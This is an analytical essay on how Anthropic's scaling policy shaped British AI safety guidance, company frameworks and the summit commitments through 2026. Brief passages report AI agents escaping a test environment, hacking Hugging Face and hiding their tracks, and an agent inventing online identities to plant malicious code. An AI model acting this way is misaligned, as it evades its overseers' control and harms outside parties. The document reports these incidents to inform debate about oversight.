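Of the things officials left out, the testing intervals probably mattered more than the numbered levels. Under Anthropic's policy, a training run that increased its computing power sixteenfold would need at least two rounds of tests, one at four times the starting level and one at sixteen, plus any due every three months. The faster a company scaled up, the more often it had to test. Under the British guidance, a company should test at "several checkpoints" before, during and after training, but it can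 choose the spacing. The numbered levels were largely labels for combinations of threshold and safeguard, and the guidance kept those combinations. Without the levels, companies are harder to compare because they can set different thresholds. But keeping them would have made one company's own classification a national reference point. Officials gave no reason for omitting the levels.

### How faithful was the transfer?

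The British guidance scores 16 on the 18-point fidelity scale.

| Element | Basis in the guidance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Companies set thresholds in advance and link them to dangerous capabilities | 2 |
| Model weight security | At a given threshold, security controls might come before even internal use | 2 |
| Deployment mitigations | Each threshold brings specific mitigations | 2 |
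| Conditions for halting deployment | No further deployment step without the agreed mitigations | 2 |
| Conditions for halting development | The same for training, with preparations to pause | 2 |
| Full capability elicitation | Outside testers can fine-tune a model and use versions without safeguards, but there is no general duty to draw out all it can do | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Tests before, during and after training, and after release | 2 |
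| Accountability | Possible board approval of the policy; notice to government before deployment | 2 |
| Updating | Companies refine their thresholds "periodically", with no date or event | 1 |
| Total | | 16 |

Two of these scores are debatable. The guidance links thresholds to weight security only in an example of what "might" happen, and it lists board approval among the things accountability mechanisms "may include". A stricter reader would give each a 1, for a total of 14. The scale is also too coarse to reflect the loss of Anthropic's three-month interval, because naming a stage of work earns full marks for timing.

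A more serious problem with using the template here is that the comparison may be circular. METR compiled its nine elements from company policies mostly written after October 2023, some when companies could already read the British guidance. If a company included external checks because British officials had recommended them, the guidance helped shape the template it now scores well against. Comparing the guidance directly with Anthropic's September policy avoids this problem and is the better basis for a verdict.

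On that comparison, the capability-scaling chapter is an emulation of Anthropic's policy. Officials reworded the parts they kept, loosened the testing schedule and added a role for the state, so the chapter is too different to count as a copy. It still goes beyond inspiration because it keeps the parts that make the policy work, including triggers that lead to consequences.

The guidance as a whole is a hybrid because it contains all nine template elements and at least five processes that the template lacks: information sharing, vulnerability reports, labels for AI-generated content, safety research and controls on training data. If these processes count as five more items, the guidance's Jaccard similarity to the template is 9/14, or 0.64. This figure is only a rough guide because the items differ so much in size.

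The guidance was voluntary. Officials called the document a "potential menu", wrote that they were not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies, and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. A company could decline to have a scaling policy, but a company that followed the chapter would commit to stopping when its safeguards were not ready.

A menu of optional practices is a poor fit for this mechanism because its parts depend on each other. A company could adopt the thresholds without the pause and still claim, with some justification, that it had used the guidance as the government intended.

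In Stone's terms, the guidance was soft transfer, and hard transfer had yet to happen. Officials wrote that readers should not treat the document as government policy that must be enacted.

### The guidance becomes a standard for companies

Outside researchers treated the menu as a standard within days of its publication. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described its contents as best practices that frontier companies should be following, and they graded the six companies against all 42. They gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for one it might have met and 0 for one it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked every score.

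| Company | Score | Main weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Reliance on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | No published scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on information sharing or outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weight security and misuse, in part because it releases model weights |

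The ranking needs careful interpretation. Only one point out of 84 separates 75% from 74%. Companies also lost marks for practices they had not yet written down, which does not mean they weren't following them, and the reviewers noted that Amazon's response was short. Anthropic's lead is partly a result of officials borrowing from its policy. It scored particularly well on capability scaling, where it was the only company with a published policy, and officials probably modelled that chapter of the guidance on it.

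Some results reflect on the guidance rather than the companies. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers concluded officials had worded too broadly. None met the practices of inviting outsiders to scrutinise training data or preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Both practices belong to the two processes that the government had suggested itself, on which the companies had made no commitments in July.

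Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, examined Anthropic alone and in more detail. Their report of March 2024 started from 27 specific practices in the British guidance. Four researchers each chose the six they thought essential, in the sense that a scaling policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk by much. Eight practices had the support of at least half the group, and the researchers merged two of these, both about thresholds, to leave seven:

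- rigorous risk assessment
- monitoring during development and after deployment
- clear risk thresholds, revised over time
- a commitment to proceed only with safeguards in place
- notice to government when a model crosses a threshold
- preparation for a pause
- external verification

The researchers thought Anthropic did well in committing to proceed only with safeguards and in preparing to pause, and they urged other companies to copy both. They also praised it for combining forecasts with tests of present abilities. They criticised its thresholds as too vague to verify, found almost nothing about informing governments, and wanted outsiders to check individual test results starting at ASL-3 rather than ASL-4. Anthropic's monitoring after deployment seemed to consist only of automated detection, so they recommended adding human oversight.

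These findings closely match the history of the text, since the company met the guidance where officials had kept Anthropic's ideas and fell short where they had added their own. The researchers chose the practices for their importance and were not studying policy transfer, so their results independently support the comparison above.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues' boldest proposal was to define thresholds as numerical limits on risk. Regulators in other industries set limits on "societal risk", the chance of a single event that kills many people. Citing a survey of these limits, they reported that the highest tolerable frequency for an event with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the most permissive limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest limit came from Czech rules for hazardous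 facilities. They tentatively suggested that companies place the ASL-4 threshold within this range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would use 1 in a million for ASL-3. Both figures refer to the risk before any safeguards.

Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was probably much higher than industrial risk limits. It applied once AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1%. On that estimate, a model could add a hundred times the risk allowed by the most permissive industrial limit before reaching ASL-4.

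A relative threshold like this one also changes with the background risk. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% as well to meet the threshold. If better public health lowered the background risk, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous. And because estimates of the background risk differ, a company could choose the one that suited it.

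The case against relative thresholds is persuasive, but the proposed replacement also has a weakness. British officials had asked for thresholds on which different observers would agree, and nobody can observe a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Test scores are easier to check. For Claude 3, Anthropic set its ASL-3 threshold for autonomous replication at passing half of a set of tasks, with a pass defined as success in at least 10% of attempts. Two evaluators could run those tasks and agree on the result, but they might still disagree by a factor of a thousand about what it implied for human lives. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure, wanted companies to link their tests to the numerical limits, and thought that a government or industry body should eventually standardise the thresholds.

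With these two reviews, the government began to influence the companies in turn. For example, Anthropic had said almost nothing about informing governments, and this became a recognised shortcoming once British officials had included such notice in their version of the idea. Neither review shows that a company changed its policy as a result. The best evidence that the government affected company behaviour is that six companies published their safety policies on the day it had asked them to.

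### Still voluntary in 2026

The British government did not turn the 2023 guidance into law over the next three years. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech after winning the election. By October 2026, the government had introduced no such legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used that power.

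The government instead continued to develop its position through guidance. On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which set out the technical practices it thought frontier companies most urgently needed. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute's staff wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies used to manage risk, especially as risks were now emerging during development.

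During the summer, Rough recounts, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment in an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The 2023 guidance covered harm from unreleased models, including harm during internal deployment. But it mainly advised companies to assess risks before training and to secure their models against theft, and security against theft does little to contain a model that escapes on its own.

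Little had changed legally since 2023. The AI Security Institute said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but hoped to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. That goes somewhat further than a menu of practices, since a standard implies that companies should do the same things, but it would still rely on their cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot legally compel a company even to share a model.

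The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026, the day after the institute's paper appeared. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), lists the witnesses in order: former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the institute and senior officials. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps.

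Most of the gaps concern things that British officials had recommended to companies in 2023. The committee found no agreed definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds, although the guidance had asked each company to set its own thresholds. It found no independent verification of safety claims, which the guidance had recommended, and no mandatory incident reporting, although the guidance had asked companies to report incidents voluntarily. It wanted stronger controls on training and internal use and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, all of which appear among the five stages in the scaling chapter. Officials had advised companies to prepare for a pause, while the committee wanted the state to have the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee's proposals on legal liability and whistleblowers have no counterpart in that chapter.

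The larger disagreement is over whether companies or the government should decide. In 2023 officials wrote that companies were "best placed" to determine which practices applied to them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. It called for targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. If ministers agreed, the state would decide the thresholds that Anthropic first set for itself. However, a select committee can only recommend this, and the institute had said the month before that it did not want to impose requirements.

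## Were governments free to choose, or were they pressed?

On 6 December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, citing the risk of losing access to them. The leading models come from the United States and, after a delay, from China. Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that a legal step which lost Britain those models "would be counterproductive". Nobody ordered him to take this position, but a government that rejects a policy for fear of losing access is not choosing entirely freely.

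### Freedom and rationality

Dolowitz and Marsh's 2000 article places policy transfers on a line from voluntary to directly imposed. At the voluntary end, perfectly rational officials choose to draw lessons from abroad. Next are officials who also choose freely but have limited time and information, then governments that feel they have little alternative, for instance because they want other countries to accept them. Treaty obligations come after that, followed by conditionality, where a government must adopt a policy to obtain something such as a loan, and finally direct imposition.

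Lodge and James object that this line merges two questions, how rational a choice was and how free it was. A grid with one axis for each would keep them separate. A debtor government may study a lender's terms carefully and accept them because default would be worse, which is rational but hardly free. A minister may also freely copy a neighbour's law after reading one admiring article, which is not very rational.

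| | Officials weighed options and consequences | Officials relied on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No evident outside pressure | Britain's scaling guidance, October 2023 | The American turn towards testing, May 2026 |
| Outside pressure | Britain's refusal to require testing, December 2026 | Empty |

Britain's 2023 guidance belongs in its cell, with some reservations. Officials adapted what they borrowed, and there is no sign that another government pressed them. However, they had no results to study and relied heavily on the companies' knowledge.

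The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Within weeks, the Trump administration was rethinking its hard line against safety measures. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A day later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and revised ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

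The likely shortcut is what psychologists call "availability", the tendency to give vivid examples more weight than duller ones that are just as informative. An administration that had dismissed safety measures and changed course after one alarming model, Mythos, fits that description, though a rational official would also have learned something from the model. It isn't clear that the administration borrowed its plan from anyone, so this is an example of one kind of choice but perhaps not of policy transfer.

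The remarks Faisal quotes describe a risk, not a threat that anyone had made, so Reynolds's refusal counts as pressed only if fear of a loss is a form of pressure. A ministry that hurriedly translated a powerful partner's AI rules to meet a trade deadline would belong in the remaining cell, but no documented case does.

### Four reasons why policies spread

The grid describes a decision but not what drove it. Diffusion researchers usually identify four mechanisms, which Gilardi (2012) defines in *Transnational diffusion*. The right-hand column below is an inference from those definitions, because the theory predates frontier AI policy.

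| Mechanism | What moves a government | What it would leave in the record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Experience elsewhere suggests what a policy will do | Officials cite test results or incidents from places that have the policy, and drop what failed there |
| Competition | It wants to attract or keep economic resources | Ministers talk about investment, and rules change soon after those of countries courting the same firms |
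| Emulation of peers | The policy seems proper or respectable, whatever its results | Officials appeal to leadership and responsibility, adopt in step with admired countries, and follow up little |
| Coercion | A stronger state or an international organisation imposes the policy | Demands, deadlines or withheld benefits precede the change, which may not outlast them |

Emulation in this list is a motive, whereas the degree of transfer with the same name does not depend on why a government borrowed. If a government reproduced a foreign law word for word to look modern, its motive would be emulation, but the degree of transfer would be copying.

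When many countries adopt the same policy, researchers can separate the mechanisms statistically. Gilardi describes work by Elkins, Guzman and Simmons on treaties that protect foreign investors. They tested for competition by checking whether countries signed more readily after their direct rivals did. A country that sells coffee to Europe should react to other coffee exporters but not to countries that sell steel to North America. They tested for learning by checking whether signing was more common when treaties had been linked to higher investment in other countries. They found evidence of both competition and learning.

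There are too few governments and too little data on results to run such tests on frontier AI. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021) argue in *Theorizing policy diffusion* that even large studies have trouble, because researchers often use one indicator for several mechanisms. Neighbouring countries may pass similar laws because they compete, watch each other or share norms, so researchers cannot identify the mechanism from proximity alone. Blatter and colleagues add that, of the four mechanisms, only coercion assumes an unequal relationship. This distinction fits AI poorly, because most governments depend on models from two countries even when they are only learning from each other.

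### Who controls access to unreleased models?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only if developers agree to share them, and access was patchy at first. In 2024, a parliamentary committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

By 2026 the institute's position looked much stronger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute recent core models before deployment. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) adds that he defended the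 voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason for the decision, and the British government did not criticise it.

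Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a senior official's explanation, which began "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners saw the models. The administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

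So developers' control over access depended on their own government. Constantin (2026) had already described this shift in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses an executive order that lets the United States preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The preview is nominally voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

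None of this was coercion as diffusion research defines it, which is pressure to adopt a policy. In its stated reasons, the White House did not demand that Britain change its rules. British ministers did, however, see from the episode how much they could lose.

It pushed British politics both ways. Reynolds's argument in December worked against a testing law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes his fear as losing technology developed overseas. That would be a bigger loss than the one in September, because it would affect every British business that uses the technology, while a withheld test copy mainly affects the institute.

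By contrast, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of its ten gaps. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had asked in July for a regulator able to compel access.

The government itself moved partly in that direction. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers tabled a clause in October that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This seems inconsistent with what Reynolds said in December. Perhaps ministers thought that a power they might rarely use would provoke developers less than requiring them to submit every model.

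The order of events also gives some reason to doubt that the September shock caused the government's reluctance to legislate. In July 2025, more than a year earlier, a minister was asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), opened with the economic benefits of AI and said that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Ministers already knew from the 2024 refusals that access could fail, but nobody had yet cut it off.

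Outside pressure can also be useful to governments. Gilardi notes that they sometimes use lenders' demands to push through unpopular reforms they wanted anyway. A minister who never wanted a testing law could similarly cite the risk to access as a reason not to pass one.

### The wish to attract AI firms

The reply of July 2025 also hints at competition. A year later, Narayan gave evidence to the same committee, under its earlier name (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that Britain's AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning and permits for data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. He had also negotiated for 100,000 specialised AI chips. The chair observed that many of the beneficiaries were American companies.

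A government that courts companies this hard has a reason not to burden them, so the pressure probably worked against binding rules. But the evidence shows only that the government had this motive, not that the motive affected policy. Narayan did not connect investment with testing when he discussed the growth zones.

Competition can also favour strict rules. Gilardi recounts the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel named after the state's limits on car emissions. Manufacturers had to meet the limits to sell in a large market, and once they had paid to do so, they had reason to want the same limits elsewhere. AI developers that already test their models thoroughly could similarly come to favour rules that require such testing.

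Britain has a further commercial reason to favour testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the country's AI assurance industry, which checks other companies' systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Mandatory independent checks would presumably bring that industry more work. The same ministry may therefore want light rules to help data centres and strict ones to help the assurance industry.

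### American trade pressure

The clearest recent example of American trade pressure on another country's digital rules is the dispute over Canada's digital services tax, a 3% levy that fell heavily on large American technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed. The timing leaves little doubt that American pressure led Canada to drop a policy it had already enacted. Canada and other countries might not abandon an AI safety rule as quickly, since such a rule raises no revenue and places different burdens on the companies.

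The United States has used its control over the supply of frontier AI. In June 2026 the administration imposed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, as Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The restrictions on one of these models, Fable 5, ended in July. RUSI links the order to national security and to a disputed flaw that adversaries might exploit. The administration was not punishing any country for its AI laws.

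Foreign governments could still draw conclusions from the loss of supply. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) presents a white paper warning that Washington had shown it could withdraw powerful models from service, and that this threatened Britain's ability to protect its networks. When the committee's chair asked Narayan in July about reducing dependence on the United States, he proposed securing enough chips, finding more suppliers and building some technology in Britain. On this evidence, the loss of supply strengthened the case for an industrial policy and had little effect on the case for the developer template.

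### Reputation among governments

Britain has presented itself as a leader in AI safety since it hosted the 2023 summit. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek common safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

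If the UK government was motivated by reputation, this pushed it towards an international agreement and, for the time being, away from a British law. Its efforts to build that reputation may also have hidden its indecision. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government positioning itself as a global leader while struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

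Ministers with no interest in prestige might have chosen the same order, though. A developer can avoid tests that only Britain requires by staying out of the British market, but staying out of all the large economies would be very expensive. Blatter and colleagues point out that some scholars defined the competition mechanism broadly enough to include this kind of cooperation, where governments set a joint standard because each government's policy affects how well the others' policies work. The G20 plan fits that definition at least as well as it fits emulation of peers.

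### Does pressure produce close copies and weak practice?

The older research gives more support to the idea that governments under pressure do little with the policies they adopt than to the idea that they copy those policies closely to show compliance. Stone (2003) argues in *Transnational Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the 'Internationalisation' of Policy* that transfer is likely to be more superficial when it is imposed or when little local learning takes place. Gilardi reports a study of labour rights in which trade with countries that protected workers well improved a country's laws more than its practice.

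Evidence is mixed on whether pressure makes governments copy policies closely. Even Latin American countries that depended on the World Bank's money departed from its advice on pensions. Such cases may understate the effect of pressure, because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments, which would have reformed least without it. The same bias would affect a study of AI rules if Washington pressed hardest on the governments with the strictest plans.

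The European Union had more success with countries that wanted to join. Gilardi cites an estimate that the prospect of membership explained about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. The strategy worked less well after the 2004 enlargement, mainly because the EU's demands, especially on minority rights, were too politically damaging at home for the remaining candidates.

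The AI evidence cannot properly test either half of the expectation about governments that others push into adopting a policy. In the British and Canadian cases, the best-documented pressure was against adoption, so there are no policies copied under pressure to compare with those copied voluntarily. Britain's 2023 guidance does show that wording close to the original is not necessarily a sign of pressure.

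Britain has also done more than its lack of legal powers would suggest. eWEEK reports that over four days in July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In one test, an agent invented online identities while trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Voluntary transfer thus led to real testing, consistent with the expectation, but two months later a request from Washington was enough to interrupt the institute's access to new models.

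A better test would need information about practice that governments do not always publish. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests. Under a voluntary system, outsiders may not learn that testing has stopped until a newspaper reports it. A binding law such as South Korea's could at least leave a record of enforcement.

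## What do summit commitments predict, and did it happen?

A promise made in front of other governments puts less pressure on a country than losing access to a model does, and most governments with an interest in frontier AI have made such a promise. Since November 2023 they have met at four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A smaller group signed another declaration, the Paris Call, in November 2026. None of these declarations is legally binding. If they explain how governments came to adopt developers' safety practices, adoption should follow a recognisable pattern.

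### The prediction

Signing a non-binding text requires little of a government and lets it look responsible beside countries it admires. Gilardi's emulation of peers works this way, so summit vocabulary should spread quickly and fairly evenly, even among countries with very different AI industries.

Detailed rules should be less likely to spread between countries. Dozens of governments can agree on a text only if it leaves out whatever any of them strongly objects to, and nobody can punish a government that signs and then does nothing. Each country would decide how specific its rules should be and whether to enforce them, which Stone would call soft transfer. Governments should also do less to keep their promises once the summit agenda changes, because they gain little credit for working on thresholds that their peers have stopped discussing.

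This prediction is an inference from general theory; the theorists did not make it about AI themselves. It would be false if governments had agreed on specific thresholds and put them into national rules on schedule.

### Bletchley: shared worries and no thresholds

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the text published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments promised to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that these might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. They only encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and mitigating harmful capabilities.

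The declaration contains no thresholds, although the British guidance published five days earlier included them. The declaration scores 3 on the 18-point fidelity scale, with one point each for passing mentions of mitigation, testing and accountability.

Participants did discuss thresholds. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a session on responsible capability scaling. Its conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), described company policies as "just the baseline" and called for better ones within months. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records a suggestion that models above certain capability thresholds should have to pass through "gates", where developers would prove them safe before release. Participants left that idea for later summits.

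A smaller group of companies and countries made a firmer promise on 2 November. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the countries agreed to develop state-led testing, "depending on their circumstances". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's safety institute the access they had promised.

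### Seoul: one text for companies and another for ministers

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most detailed text of the series, but companies made the promises in it. Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do this.

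The companies also promised to seek advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share with them some details too sensitive to publish. The commitments gave governments no power to check whether the companies complied.

Governments made much looser promises. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to international cooperation. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI, and planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify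 thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit.

The ministers gave two examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

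Scoring the two Seoul texts side by side shows how differently they treat the developer template.

| Element | What the companies promised | Companies' text | Ministers' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds for severe risk, which capabilities may define | 2 | 1 |
| Model weight security | Security controls for unreleased weights, to keep risk below a threshold | 2 | 0 |
| Deployment mitigations | Changes to a system's behaviour, for the same purpose | 2 | 1 |
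| Conditions for halting deployment | No deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below a threshold | 2 | 0 |
| Conditions for halting development | No development in the same situation | 2 | 0 |
| Full capability elicitation | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | Internal roles and reviews, and an account of any outside involvement | 1 | 1 |
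| Updating | Public notice of changes, but no date or event that requires one | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 5 |

The companies' text comes close to the British guidance, which scored 16. A stricter reader would give the companies' text 11, because a note lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, deployment contexts or other factors instead of capabilities. That reader would take off a point each for thresholds, weight security and deployment mitigations. The ministers' point for elicitation is also generous, because they wrote only that assessing risk may involve measuring capabilities without mitigations in place.

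Later adopters probably got developers' safety practices through the Seoul commitments. Full elicitation is the only practice the commitments omit entirely, so its absence from a national text would be a useful clue that the text drew on them.

The wording also suggests that developers' ideas reached the Seoul text by way of the UK government. The Seoul thresholds depend on the risk that remains after safeguards, like the British thresholds but unlike Anthropic's original levels. The companies' list of current best practices, which precedes the numbered commitments, covers the same topics as their promises to the White House in July 2023, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* acknowledges this influence. The Seoul text is therefore a hybrid, although its central mechanism is still recognisably the developers'.

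### How many companies published a policy?

The companies' deadline was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, bringing the total to twenty, and the British government last added names to its official list on 7 February, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Twelve of the twenty signatories, including ten of the original sixteen, had published a policy by March 2025. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed twelve that December. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

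All twelve companies in the index with a published policy had signed the Seoul commitments, so the number of publishers equals the number of signatories with a policy. The two numbers could later differ, since a company can publish a policy without signing the commitments.

Most of the policies came out close to the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when they signed, and the other nine followed after the summit. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that at least twelve companies had frameworks, over half of them announced in 2025. Since METR had counted twelve by March, most of the 2025 frameworks probably appeared in the first three months of the year. Publication seems to have stopped after that, and the signatories that had not published around the deadline still had not done so as of December.

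*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had produced a framework. Mistral, from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, had not produced one either, so nationality alone does not explain the failures.

Publishing a document is also a lenient standard. Nine of the twenty signatories had a published policy with capability thresholds, the template's central element. This count excludes Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, whose policies lack them. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so the count may be a little too strict.

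*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve policies and found their commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the promises, judged that companies had fallen short but credited many of them with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

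### The agenda moves: Paris and New Delhi

The ministers' promise was also due at the Paris summit, which the host had renamed the AI Action Summit. The governments' statement there was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China signed the Paris statement after staying out of the Seoul Declaration. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement.

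The thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose were still unsettled in August 2025, when *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) described it as unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Participants in a discussion at the Paris summit had said that setting thresholds was difficult partly because frontier systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few accidents from which to estimate risk. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been young when people began to discuss its thresholds.

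The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, drew far more signatures. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, and that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. It opens with the principle of welfare for all and the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

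The Indian government also announced two voluntary commitments on frontier AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. One was about understanding how people use AI, and the other about testing it in more languages and settings. Both are sensible goals, particularly in India, but they have little to do with the promises made in Seoul. TIME observed that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts at coordination. It also quoted Michael Kratsios, a White House official, as saying in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

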